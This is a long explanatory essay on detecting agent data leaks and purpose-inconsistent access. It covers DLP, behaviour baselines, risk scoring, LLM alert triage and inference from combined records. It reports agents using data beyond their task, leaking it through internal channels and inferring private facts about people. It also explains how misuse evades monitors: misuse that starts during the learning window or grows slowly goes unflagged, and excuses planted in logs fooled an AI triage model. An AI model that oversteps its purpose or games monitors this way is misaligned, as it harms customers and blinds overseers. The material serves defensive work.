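DLP products monitor network traffic such as email and messaging, endpoints such as laptops and servers, and cloud storage, according to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* (2026). Monitoring these places suited an office where people downloaded files and then sent them to someone. Gartner analyst Andrew Bales told IT Brew that information no longer moves this way, because agents can connect directly to a data source through interfaces such as the Model Context Protocol.

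The billing agent reads the claims note through a tool call to the database. It may save its summary to shared memory or send it to a second agent that drafts letters. Only the finished letter passes through the email gateway, and its text is about a discount.

*AgentLeak* shows how much data can travel by these internal routes. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each gives a system of agents a store of sensitive fields (a median of 29) and a task that needs about three of them. One agent coordinates and hands work to another. El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a leak whenever a field the task did not need appeared in a channel. They ran the scenarios on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and obtained 4,979 usable runs.

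When several agents split the work, final outputs leaked data in 27.2% of runs, shared memory in 46.7% and messages between agents in 68.8%. Final outputs leaked data in 43.2% of runs when a single agent did the same tasks. An auditor who read only the final outputs would therefore conclude that splitting the work improved privacy, even though the share of runs with a leak anywhere rose to 68.9%.

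In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%), El Yagoubi and colleagues found a clean output but a leak in an internal channel. They report this as the share of violations that output-only audits miss, but the 4,979 runs include some with no leak. Among runs that leaked through any channel, an output-only audit would have missed about 60%. In healthcare, the field closest to the insurer's, 62.4% of all runs had an internal leak and a clean output.

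This benchmark counts a breach of data minimisation as a leak, even if nobody outside the system received the data. Its leak rates are also inconsistent. Half the scenarios include an attack. For runs without one, the paper reports a message leak rate of 69.3% in one place and 28% to 35% in another. It attributes the gap to attacks, but they cannot explain the 69.3% figure, since those runs had none. In a smaller set of attack-free tests designed to stress defences, outputs leaked more often than internal channels (48% against 31%). These tests provide the most direct evidence about where to place a filter. Filtering final outputs cut their leak rate from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%, because internal messages did not pass through the filter.

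Agents may leak as much sensitive data through tool calls as through messages. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents put unneeded sensitive data into tool-call arguments in 62% to 86% of cases. Ordinary detectors also perform poorly on tool calls. Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector found 85.3% of formatted identifiers in messages between agents but only 39.2% in tool arguments, where a value often appears without the surrounding words that would help identify it.

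Adding an agent also adds a recipient. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's main tests, the share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% however the agents were arranged. But when they added agents beyond the original two, at least one of the new agents received protected values in 34% to 52% of scenarios. Disclosure occurred in 25.9% of turns where one agent asked another to confirm a specific value, compared with less than 3% of turns of any other kind. A reply of just "yes" would disclose the value without containing any text that content matching could detect.

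Leak rates also depend on the software that connects the agents. With the same model and tasks, they ranged from 43.4% on AutoGen to 0.3% on Google's Agent Development Kit, so an organisation can't infer its own rate from either benchmark.

DLP often acts late even on the routes it covers. IT Brew reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey of more than 430 IT professionals, released in October 2026. Respondents said that DLP blocked the data before it left in only 16% of detections, and that just over a third of incidents were discovered after the data had left. Only 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report on how often employees had sent sensitive data to AI tools. The Alliance ran the survey with Jazz, which sells an AI-based DLP product and benefits if older products seem to fail. A low blocking rate can also be deliberate, since many security teams prefer alerts to interrupting legitimate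 work.

A check can also fail at a point the vendor claims to cover. Press reports in February 2026 described a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a user's mail and documents. Its chat feature had been summarising emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders even though the emails were labelled confidential and a DLP policy should have excluded them. Microsoft blamed a code error and said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. But the labels were meant to restrict what Copilot did with mail its users could already open.

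### The same note for a dispute and for a sales pitch

Even a content detector that made no mistakes and covered every channel would miss the billing agent's improper reads. They return the same note as its proper reads, so the detector would report the same member number, diagnosis and prognosis for both.

The insurer can have alerts for both reads or for neither. If it chooses both, its staff will get an alert for every legitimate dispute that requires a note. No threshold separates the two reads, and more training data wouldn't help, so the detector needs another input.

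Ogundoyin and Ikram's filter, RECONS, detects a sensitive value, checks whether the agent about to receive it is authorised to have it, and masks or rewrites the value only if not. They compared it with Presidio, an open-source detection tool that ignores the recipient, and with a filter that blanks out everything it detects.

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures kept |
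|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanking out everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Giving the filter the recipient's identity barely changed how much leaked, but it kept the filter from blocking most of the legitimate traffic. The size of that benefit is uncertain because only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained anything a recipient was allowed to have. The paper also reports that no authorised disclosures arrived when there was no filter, although nearly all of them should have.

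A recipient check would stop the sales manager's list but not the retention offer, which has the same recipients as the dispute. If the insurer gave retention work to a separate agent, the two purposes would have different recipients, and a filter could keep claims notes away from the retention agent.

### What semantic classifiers and inherited labels solve

DLP vendors have two main responses to these problems. The first is to detect meaning rather than wording. IT Brew reports Gartner's finding that vendors now use small and large language models, along with behavioural analytics, to identify unusual movements of data. Such a classifier could well flag the one-line summary about the customer's back, and the test results for language-model judges are encouraging. In addition to the 92.6% in *AgentLeak*, Ogundoyin and Ikram's judge identified 39 of 40 leaks in a small sample and raised no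 false alarms on 20 clean texts.

Performance was much weaker in a complete system. RECONS includes that judge for free text, yet 55.7% of the values that are sensitive by meaning still reached someone unauthorised. Across all types of value, the filter had never detected 95.5% of the remaining disclosures. Buyers should therefore ask for results on whole runs, including tool calls, as well as on selected passages.

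A classifier also has to cover the right category of content. *Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov et al., 2026) tested two general safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, on answers that revealed personal attributes, harmed someone's reputation or repeated dangerous falsehoods. Their average F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect detector, were 0.01 and 0.17. Neither product is a DLP classifier and the test involved no agents, so the scores don't measure how well a medical-data classifier would do. They are a good reason not to assume that a safety filter the company already runs on its model can also detect medical data.

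The second reply is to make labels follow the data. If the agent opens a note labelled "medical", the software puts the same label on whatever the agent writes afterwards. If the agent opens several sources, the software applies the strictest of their labels. Rewording the text doesn't remove the label, because the label depends on which sources the agent opened. This method could also cover the internal routes if every tool, memory store and agent passes the label on, but the label is lost at any component that has no field for it.

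However, the labels spread too far. Once the agent has opened the note to settle the dispute, even its plain reply, "You had two separate appointments", is labelled medical. If the insurer blocks all medical content in outgoing mail, the agent can't answer the customer. If it exempts mail to the customer the data describes, the retention offer goes through too.

Semantic classifiers and inherited labels both help detect reworded data, and inherited labels also improve coverage in a well-connected system. Neither detects whether the agent used a medical note for a dispute or for a sale.

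### Settings worth keeping for agents

The most useful change is to route every tool call, memory write and message between agents through one gateway, where the insurer can scan them before they take effect. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype of such a gateway and tested it on 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data that the prototype removed. The prototype started with a list of the fields each task allowed. A billing agent's purpose statement contains the same kind of list, so the gateway can check field names as well as contents. Checking names doesn't require guessing what a bare number means.

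Exact data matching is worth running at that gateway for member numbers, policy numbers and bank details. It needs few resources, makes few errors and catches an agent that copies a whole table into an email. Patterns need tuning to the company's own formats. Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector found 19.6% of local phone numbers at first and 99.3% after they added a recogniser for that format. Fingerprints suit long documents and standard forms better than two-line notes.

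Data loss prevention should block only matches that are reliable and clearly outside the statement, such as a list of member numbers going to an address not among the allowed recipients. A classifier that raises false alarms on 6% of clean texts would interrupt too many disputes if it triggered blocking, so its results should go to a reviewer or add weight to other evidence. Labels should carry over to the agent's outputs by default, for the same use.

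The insurer can also plant a few invented customers with unique names in its claims records. No genuine dispute involves them, so if one of their names appears in a message or tool call, the agent has read or copied data it had no reason to access. El Yagoubi and colleagues used planted markers partly to confirm that their monitoring captured each channel, and the insurer can run the same check when it connects a new tool.

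Logs need their own protection. In *AgentLeak*'s smaller sample, sensitive data appeared in system logs more often than in tool calls (85% against 74% of scenarios for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), because the logs include the agent's written reasoning. A DLP alert that quotes a diagnosis creates another copy of it. The gateway should instead record which fields the agent read, their labels, the recipient and the case number for every call, whether or not anything matched. A reviewer can then use the case number to check whether the dispute was still open when the agent handled the diagnosis, which an alert alone would not show.

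## Running behaviour analytics on agents

Unlike DLP, which examines content, behaviour analytics tools examine activity: how many records an identity reads, when, in what order, and where it sends messages. If the insurer's agent begins to use medical notes for sales, its behaviour may also change. The tools can detect this only if the change is large compared with the agent's ordinary variation, and only if their baseline comes from activity before the misuse began.

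### From logs to a z-score

A baseline is a statistical picture of an identity's usual activity. The tool builds it from features, which are quantities it calculates from the logs. For the billing agent, these could include the number of claims records it reads per day, the tables it opens and the addresses it writes to. The tool collects them over a learning window and treats the result as normal. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) built working versions of the common methods to compare them. The learning window was 12 hours for the logs of a simulated company and 30 days for a dataset of invented office workers.

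Some features are lists, such as the tables an agent has opened, and the tool can flag anything that is not yet on the list. For numbers, a common measure is the z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is today's value, *μ* is the average over the learning window, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how far daily values typically are from the average.

Suppose the billing agent reads an average of 400 claims records a day with a standard deviation of 120, and the tool alerts at three standard deviations above the average. The threshold is 400 + 3 × 120 = 760 reads. The agent then starts checking claims notes for retention offers, which adds 50 improper reads to an otherwise average day. The total of 450 is 50 / 120 = 0.42 standard deviations above the average, so the tool doesn't alert. On such a day the agent could make 360 improper reads without exceeding the threshold.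 If the insurer lowered the threshold enough to catch the 50, the tool would alert on about one ordinary day in three.

The insurer can do better by averaging over a longer period, because random variation in the average shrinks as the number of days grows. If the agent makes 50 extra reads every day, the average will be three standard errors too high after 52 days. But a steady 12.5% rise in disputes would have the same effect.

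A better feature helps more. Most of the variation in daily reads probably comes from the number of disputes, so the insurer can measure reads per dispute instead. Suppose the agent handles 100 disputes a day and reads an average of four claims records for each, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the daily ratio. The 50 extra reads raise the ratio to 4.5, so *z* is 3.3 and the tool alerts. One improper read would raise the ratio by only 0.01, which is too little to trigger an alert.

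### Peer groups, isolation forests and sequence models

A tool can also compare an identity with a peer group that does similar work. *A Consensus-Bayesian Framework for Detecting Malicious Activity in Enterprise Directory Access Graphs* (Uppuluri, Noushad and Kumar, 2026) groups users by the directories they share and looks for members who depart from the group's pattern, but it tests this only in simulation. A billing agent's obvious peers are other copies of it, which run the same model with the same instructions and so are likely to overstep in the same way. In the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, the models that drifted most did so on the same tasks run after run. Human billing clerks might be a more useful comparison if the insurer compares reads per dispute rather than total volume.

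An isolation forest considers many features at once. It repeatedly splits the recorded days in two, using a random cut-off on a random feature, until each day is on its own. An odd day needs few cuts because few other days resemble it. The forest repeats this process many times and scores each day by the average number of cuts needed to isolate it. It could flag a day with 450 claims reads and only 40 disputes, even if each figure was normal by itself. A day with 450 reads and 100 disputes would take many more cuts to isolate.

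Sequence models learn the usual order of events. Canale's version looks at an identity's last two events and alerts if the next one is not among the ten that most often follow them. The billing agent usually opens a dispute, reads the billing record, perhaps reads a claims note, and replies. Opening the note again after the reply might count as unusual, so sequence models are the most promising standard method for detecting the retention offer. However, the same order occurs when a customer writes back with another question about the charge.

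### Adding weak signals into a risk score

Any of these methods can produce a signal too weak to justify an alert, so many tools add signals together into a risk score for each identity. One formula for this is the "noisy-OR", which Canale used:

*r*(new) = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

The risk *r* starts at zero, and *w* is the weight of the latest signal. Suppose the agent opens an unfamiliar table (weight 0.4) and then sends a message to an unfamiliar address (weight 0.5). Its risk rises to 0.4 and then to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is Canale's threshold for an alert. Risk also halves every six hours, so if the agent sent the message six hours after opening the table, its risk would reach only 0.6.

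Canale's best versions reduce the weight of rules that fire often. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.2 if it fires 30 times. This removes a lot of noise, but it also discounts frequent misuse. If every improper read looks ordinary, each signal has a weight of zero and the risk never rises, however many reads the agent makes.

### Ten improper reads in 100,000

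A z-score on one agent's daily total causes few false alarms. If the totals follow a bell curve, an ordinary day's total will be more than three standard deviations above the mean about once in two years. But to find individual improper reads, the insurer needs a detector that classifies every read, and improper reads may be very rare.

Suppose the insurer has 250 agents making 400 reads each per day, or 100,000 in total, and 10 of these reads are purpose-inconsistent, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector that catches 90% of improper reads and wrongly flags 1% of proper ones would produce 9 true alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing each day's alerts would take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people.

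In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half the alerts to be true, the detector can raise only 9 false alarms a day among 99,990 proper reads. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, more than a hundred times lower than 1%. Catching every improper read instead of 90% of them would add only one true alert a day.

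Nobody knows the base rate of improper reads by agents in ordinary use, and it could be much higher. If 1% of reads were improper, the same detector would raise 900 true alerts and 990 false ones. But misuse that common probably also occurred during the learning window, and the tool would then have learned it as normal.

### What agents do to a baseline

All these calculations assume that each identity has one owner and a stable history, but agents often have neither. When an agent works under an employee's login, or several agents share one account, the baseline combines their behaviour.

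A claims supervisor might read an average of 60 records a day, with a standard deviation of 15. If she looks up another 50 out of curiosity, *z* is 3.3 and the tool raises an alert. She then lends her login to an agent that reads 400 records a day. The first day raises an alert, which someone dismisses because the new agent accounts for the extra reads. After the tool relearns the login's baseline, the average is 460 reads a day, with a standard deviation of about 121. Her 50 extra reads now give a *z* of only 0.41, so the tool misses her misuse and would also miss similar misuse by the agent.

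The tool cannot easily separate the two by behaviour. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied how to find unapproved agents on employees' computers. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to an ordinary online service instead of a language model. In a small test on one workstation, both of their purely behavioural rules flagged every twin as an agent. They could tell agents from twins only by identifying the service at the other end. The insurer can avoid the problem by giving each agent its own account and recording on whose behalf it acts.

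Agents can also be too short-lived to have a history. An employee may create one for a single job and delete it the same afternoon, before even a 12-hour learning window ends. Canale did not score attacks that began during that window, so the results do not cover such agents. The insurer could pool the history of all agents built from the same template, provided the template has one purpose.

An agent's workload comes in bursts. If a billing fault charges hundreds of customers twice, the agent may read 1,200 claims records the next day, giving a *z* of 6.7 even though the work is legitimate. If an administrator then raises the threshold to prevent another false alarm, more misuse can go undetected. Dividing the number of records read by the number of disputes fixes the problem in this case, but a general-purpose assistant has no single task to count.

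Supplier updates can shift a baseline overnight. A new model might read six claims records per dispute instead of four because it checks more carefully or because it is collecting material for tasks nobody gave it, and the counts would be the same in both cases. Uppuluri and colleagues note that behaviour analytics models often need retraining as behaviour shifts, but retraining after an update also teaches the tool to treat any new misuse as normal. Frequent changes also weaken alerts on new activity. When people in Canale's simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, one fusion method's detection of attacks using new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%, because a first-seen program was no longer unusual.

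The most serious problem is misuse that starts on the agent's first day. If the billing agent makes its 50 improper reads throughout the learning window, the baseline becomes 450 reads and the threshold rises to 810. If the agent later stopped misusing claims notes, that change would be a deviation from its baseline. Human misconduct can also enter a baseline, but an employee usually has some honest history first. An agent that oversteps because extra information looks useful may do so from its first task.

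Misuse that grows slowly is almost as hard to detect. Suppose the tool recalculates its baseline from the previous 30 days, and the agent's role widens so that it makes five more improper reads each day than the day before. A typical day is about 78 reads above the moving average, with a *z* of around 0.6. After 100 days the agent makes 500 improper reads a day, more than its original workload, and the tool still raises no alert on a typical day.

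Before trusting a baseline, the insurer should therefore check some of the reads in the learning window against the purpose statement. It should also keep that first baseline for comparison instead of relying only on one that updates itself.

### The case for agent baselines

Some specialists argue that agents suit behaviour analytics better than people do. In *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) reason that agents are more predictable in some respects because they follow programmed objectives and constraints. But they also expect agents to be able to evade detection in more sophisticated ways, and they say that distinguishing legitimate adaptation from compromise remains an open problem.

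In the TechRadar opinion piece *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw of the security vendor Exabeam argues that agents need their own baselines. Activity at 3 a.m. may be suspicious for an employee, but it is normal for an agent, and so is using dozens of services within seconds. Whitelaw also recommends checking whether a sequence of actions still fits the agent's objective, because individually legitimate steps can cause harm together. This check requires a statement of the agent's purpose as well as a baseline.

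The argument for separate baselines is sound but incomplete. An agent with one job and its own account may use the same four tools for months, so a fifth tool is a much stronger signal than it would be for an employee with varied work. Suppose the standard deviation of the billing agent's daily reads were 20 instead of 120. Fifty extra reads would then give a *z* of 2.5, just below the threshold, and 61 would raise an alert. But an agent's misuse can be as regular as the rest of its work, for example if it writes a retention offer whenever a customer mentions leaving.

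Microsoft now sells agent baselines in Entra ID Protection, its identity-monitoring product. According to Microsoft, the product learns each agent's normal activity and flags spikes in sign-ins, failed access attempts, sign-ins on behalf of risky users and access to unfamiliar resources. The company says unfamiliar access can mean an attacker is after resources "beyond the agent's intended purpose". But the product compares a resource with those the agent usually accesses, so the claims table would not count as unfamiliar for the billing agent, which opens it all day. These detections also run offline, so they do not stop an access as it happens. They can still limit later damage, because a Microsoft-managed policy automatically blocks agents rated high-risk.

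Microsoft Purview, a suite of data-security tools, monitors a wider range of agent activity. Its Insider Risk Management tool, originally built to score employees' risk, now scores agents separately. Microsoft (2025) announced a preview starting in December 2025, with a policy that automatically covers agents built on its Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry platforms and raises alerts when their activity exceeds set thresholds. Microsoft (2026) moved the planned general release from spring 2026 to between mid-June and the end of July.

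Administrators can also add agents to other Purview policies, but must do so explicitly. According to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls*, the template for risky AI use detects prompt injection, references to protected material, and sensitive information in prompts and responses in agents. When an agent sets off a trigger such as data exfiltration, the tool starts scoring its activity. The retention offer, which a simple DLP rule also misses, would probably not set off that trigger.

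Purview's older template for misuse of patient data, as Microsoft described it in 2025, can match an employee's address with a patient's. A match is a clue about purpose because it may reveal that the employee is looking up a neighbour or relative. An agent has no home address, so this clue is available for an agent's access only if the log also names the employee who gave it the task.

Microsoft advertised these features as "precise detection", but none of the descriptions includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. A buyer should treat the risk score as a useful signal of unknown accuracy.

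### Canale's comparison of detection methods

Canale's preprint, dated November 2026, provides rates, although it has a single author and most of its results come from simulation. The simulated company, based on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure, has 200 people, 23 software services and 35 types of log, which record about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, including stolen accounts and bulk copying of user data, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

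The main measure is how many attacks a method finds before it has raised ten false positives a day, on the reasoning that analysts can read only so many alerts. These are averages over ten simulations:

| Method | Attacks found | False positives a day | Attacks found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Isolation forest | 36% | 270 | 3% |
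| Sequence model | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Fixed rules with tuned exceptions | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned fusion of signals by identity | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Behaviour baselines alone found more than half the attacks, but raised so many false positives that the attacks were hard to pick out. The fusion methods combine baseline signals with rules, using a risk score like the one above. Graph fusion also passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked identities, so that weak signals about an employee, her laptop and a program she runs can add up. Canale used the correct answers to find each method's best cut-off for the ten-a-day figures, which a real security team couldn't do. With cut-offs fixed in advance, the tuned fusion methods found nearly as many attacks but exceeded ten false positives a day in some of the test simulations.

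Linking identities helped most with attacks that left traces in several systems, raising detection within the budget from 62% to 81%. For attacks confined to one layer of the infrastructure, detection rose only from 63% to 66%.

At first, every method that stayed within the alert budget missed bulk reads and copying that appeared in a single log. Canale then added baselines for how much each identity read from each table at each hour of the day, and similar baselines for copying between sites. With these, the recommended system found 29 of these 39 attacks without extra false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour flagged nightly backups as attacks and missed most of the unusual copying. Because Canale added the baselines after seeing the gap, the result does not show how well the system would detect other kinds of attack it had not been designed to catch.

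Another test included ten attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules. Tuned graph fusion found 97% of the attacks known during tuning but 30% of the new types.

Results on outside data varied widely. On the dataset of invented office workers, behaviour baselines found 89% of insider cases with 291 false positives a day, and 53% when limited to ten a day, which is much better than in the main simulation. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they raised about 32,000 false positives a day and found nothing within the limit of ten. Those records came from one log with no information linking people to devices. Many companies' data is closer to that than to 35 well-connected logs.

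### Letting a language model sort the alerts

Companies increasingly use language models to reduce alert backlogs. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent* describes an AI agent that sorts Purview's insider-risk alerts, including those about other agents. Canale's results are a reason for caution about this approach.

In a two-day simulation, a fusion method detected 39 of 73 attacks. A language model then read each alert, along with some of the underlying events and facts about the person's role and usual hours, and could close the alert as harmless. This cut false positives by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to around 3. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and a cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did so for 17 (44%), so analysts would not have been alerted to those attacks.

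Attackers could make this worse by writing excuses into fields that appear in the logs. Direct commands to the model rarely worked, but claims that a tool was part of an authorised urgent repair often did. With up to eight attempts, an attacker got Flash-Lite to close 56% of the cases it would otherwise have kept open. Even without an attacker, the billing agent might explain its own query as "reviewing claim history to help the customer", which sounds like billing work to anyone who hasn't compared it with the purpose statement.

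The model did better when a fixed policy limited which alerts it could close. Canale's recommended system sends the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only when it reports at least 90% confidence. With Gemini 4, this system caught 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, and the model dismissed none of the attacks already detected. In three new simulations, the system caught 57% and the model dismissed four detected attacks. A company using such a system should have people check some of the alerts the model closes, because the alert count falls whether those alerts were false alarms or real attacks.

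### How far the results apply to purpose-inconsistent access

Canale's attacks are intrusions and insider abuse, and most are more noticeable than the billing agent's misuse. In one type, a service reads 10 to 30 times its usual volume of data. For the billing agent, that would be 4,000 to 12,000 claims records a day, while the retention offers raise its daily reads from 400 to 450. The 71% detection rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a tool would detect this misuse. The rate depends on unusual signals that graph fusion can combine, and the retention offers may produce none.

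The limit on analysts' attention does carry over, because it comes from the base rate and not from the type of attack. It would be worse in practice because real attacks are rarer. The simulated company suffered about 35 attacks a day, so ten false positives a day came with roughly 25 detected attacks. At the same false positive rate, a company with one real case a month would read about 300 false alerts per case, even if it detected every case. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, one fusion method's detection rate within the same budget fell from 62% to 32%.

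Specific baselines should also be useful for agents. An insurer can count claims reads by agent, table and hour, and divide the counts by the number of open disputes, without buying a new product. The warning about unfamiliar attacks should apply to agents too, since few security teams have tuned a rule to detect an agent using permitted records for the wrong task.

One of Canale's insider attacks does resemble purpose-inconsistent access. An engineer uses an emergency privilege when there is no emergency. A rule can detect this by checking whether an incident was reported in the previous hour. This tests the reason for the access and needs no statistics. The equivalent rule for the billing agent would flag a claims read with no open dispute, if the agent's logs record the case number.

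### Misuse that behaviour analytics can catch

Behaviour analytics is still worth running on agents because some of the most damaging misuse is conspicuous. If the billing agent copied 40,000 claims records in a day, *z* would be 330. The tool could detect that without any information about the agent's purpose, even if the agent had disguised the content so that DLP could not recognise it. Rob Juncker gives the example of an agent that copied a company's entire OneDrive, which was discovered in much this way.

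Behaviour analytics can also detect a sudden change in what an agent accesses. If an agent has read only billing, contact and claims records for six months and then opens personnel files, the first read should raise an alert, if its permissions allow that read. Its first message to an outside address should also raise an alert. Repeated failed access attempts can indicate that an agent is looking for ways around its limits, or that a thief is testing its stolen credentials. An account that becomes active again after its project has ended also warrants a check.

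These tools can even catch purpose-inconsistent access when it is large and sudden. If the sales manager asks the billing agent for a list of customers with costly conditions, the agent might read 700 extra claims records in one afternoon, bringing the day's total to 1,100 and *z* to 5.8. The alert would show only an unusual number of reads, but the manager's request would be in the agent's log from the same afternoon.

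## Controlling the combination of permitted sources

An agent can reach a sensitive conclusion by combining a few records, each of which it had a good reason to open. It can do this without handling recognisably sensitive content or behaving unusually.

Suppose the insurer also sells car cover and bills it to the same account as health cover. A customer disputes a late-payment fee. The billing agent sees from her payments that her direct debit failed because she changed her bank account that month. The reminder went to an address that no longer matches her contact record, so she has moved. A small refund on her car policy is labelled "named driver removed", meaning the policy no longer covers a second driver. All three facts help explain the fee, and the agent cancels it. It then adds "Recently separated, may want a single policy" to her file, although no record at the insurer mentions a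 separation.

That month, 400 of the insurer's 20,000 customers changed their bank account. Thirty of those also moved, and four of the thirty also removed a named driver. Each change is ordinary, but only one customer in 5,000 made all three. The agent's conclusion is still a guess, because a widow could make the same three changes, and so could a woman whose adult son has bought his own car.

The agent both aggregated and synthesized information here. Aggregation brings together individually permitted items whose combination is more sensitive than any one of them. Synthesis produces a new statement that appears in none of the sources. A spreadsheet with the three changes side by side would be aggregation without synthesis, and any reader could draw the conclusion from it.

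Content matching fails because no source records the separation, so there is no stored value to load into an exact-match list and no document to fingerprint. Inherited labels fail too, because even the strictest label among the three sources is too weak for information about a marriage breakdown. A semantic classifier might flag the sentence in the file, but not if the agent wrote nothing and only offered her a single policy. A volume alert is even less likely to fire, because the agent read only a handful of entries for one open dispute.

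Ordinary access control also checks each read separately, whether its rules depend on the user's job, on attributes of the user and the data, or on relationships such as "handles this case". *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) points out that such rules don't determine whether a user may have a result *r* = *f*(*d*₁, …, *dⱼ*) that an agent produces by combining sources *d*₁ to *dⱼ*, even if the agent may read each source. Here *f* is a neural network whose behaviour nobody has specified, and the agent may choose its sources while it works. Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, calls the general problem unsolved.

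### The inference problem before agents

Database researchers have studied this since the 1970s as the inference problem. They began with statistical databases, which release totals but not individual entries. Suppose an employer's health scheme has 60 members with physiotherapy claims of £21,400, and the total excluding women born in 1961 is £19,000. If there is only one such woman, her claims came to £2,400. A rule against totals for small groups doesn't prevent this, because both totals cover at least 59 people. In 1979 Dorothy Denning and colleagues showed that an asker can nearly always pad a forbidden question with other people's entries in this way, and they called the padding a tracker.

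Combining permitted sources can also identify people in records released without names. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney took hospital records that a Massachusetts state agency had released without names and compared them with the Cambridge voter list, which she had bought for $20. Six people on the list shared the governor's date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code, so she could identify the governor's medical record. She later estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got 63%.

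Sweeney started with a medical record and found the patient's name. Removing names protects, at best, against that kind of inference. It does nothing to stop the billing agent from finding a private fact about someone whose name it already has.

Governments apply this idea when classifying information. Under Executive Order 13526, which has governed classification in the United States since 2009, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship". That association must itself meet the standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. This is also a good test for the insurer's customer file, but someone has to see or imagine the combination before they can apply it.

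### How readily agents combine what they read

Until recently such inferences took skill and patience. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. They gave an agent two of a person's ratings, with the dates and scores slightly altered, and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. GPT-5 succeeded in 79.2% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method, which specialists had built for this task, depending on its settings. In another test, an agent with web access was given 40 search histories from a 2006 AOL release, which Ko and colleagues had chosen for their recurring clues, and correctly named ten people.

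Agents also identify people by combining sources when nobody asks them to. In one set of tasks, agents received two small tables and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. One person appeared in both tables, but anonymously in one of them. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 70% to 80% of the tasks, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. The tables had only ten rows each, which makes a match much easier to spot than it would be among 20,000 customers.

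Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, came closer to measuring the separation. In one scenario, an assistant prepares an expense report for a user's manager. It finds a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, a contact who recruits for a competitor and a search about non-compete clauses. It then tells the manager that the user may be looking for another job. Across 1,000 invented tasks, six models completed 98.0% and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two sources to 93.4% when it depended on five.

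These rates don't estimate how often agents do this in practice, because every task placed the necessary fragments in results that the agent had to read, and the researchers had checked that the fragments supported the conclusion. Some of the conclusions may also have needed little reasoning. In one example from Qiao and colleagues, the model only had to look up a code from one source in a legend from another. But a billing agent will often see the fragments too, because it needs the same records to settle the dispute.

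The combination can also happen outside the organisation. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents that read private company documents and search the web. An observer who sees only the searches can piece together what the documents contain. For example, two searches about a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, followed by one that mentions 15%, suggest that its traffic grew by 15%. One small model leaked private information this way in 34.0% of tasks. Training that penalised searches that revealed private information cut this to 6.5% and improved the model's answers. Training for correct answers alone made the leaks worse.

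Some evidence suggests that disclosures happen early rather than accumulating slowly. Ogundoyin and Ikram followed 970 conversations among agents for up to 20 turns and counted each protected value the first time it appeared. Of 311 first disclosures, 188 came in the second and third turns, and later turns added little. Ogundoyin and Ikram counted values that already existed in the data, not new conclusions, so the result doesn't rule out gradual inference, but it suggests that a limit has to apply from the first few steps.

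Instructions to the model help in some tests and hardly at all in others. Qiao and colleagues told models to disclose only what the task required, or to respect privacy law, and the lowest leak rate was still 69.8%. Ko and colleagues told models not to link records to identities. In ordinary business tasks, this cut identification by Claude 4.5 from 77% to 7% and slightly reduced the quality of its work. The tests differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the gap is that Ko's instruction forbade a particular act, which is a reason to name the excluded conclusions in the agent's instructions as well as in its purpose statement. However, when a user asked about a specific person, the same instruction made Claude 4.5 refuse so much legitimate work that its task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

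A reviewer who looks for such conclusions should also read the agent's written reasoning, if the insurer keeps it. When Qiao and colleagues switched on reasoning in four models, in 11% of cases the sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

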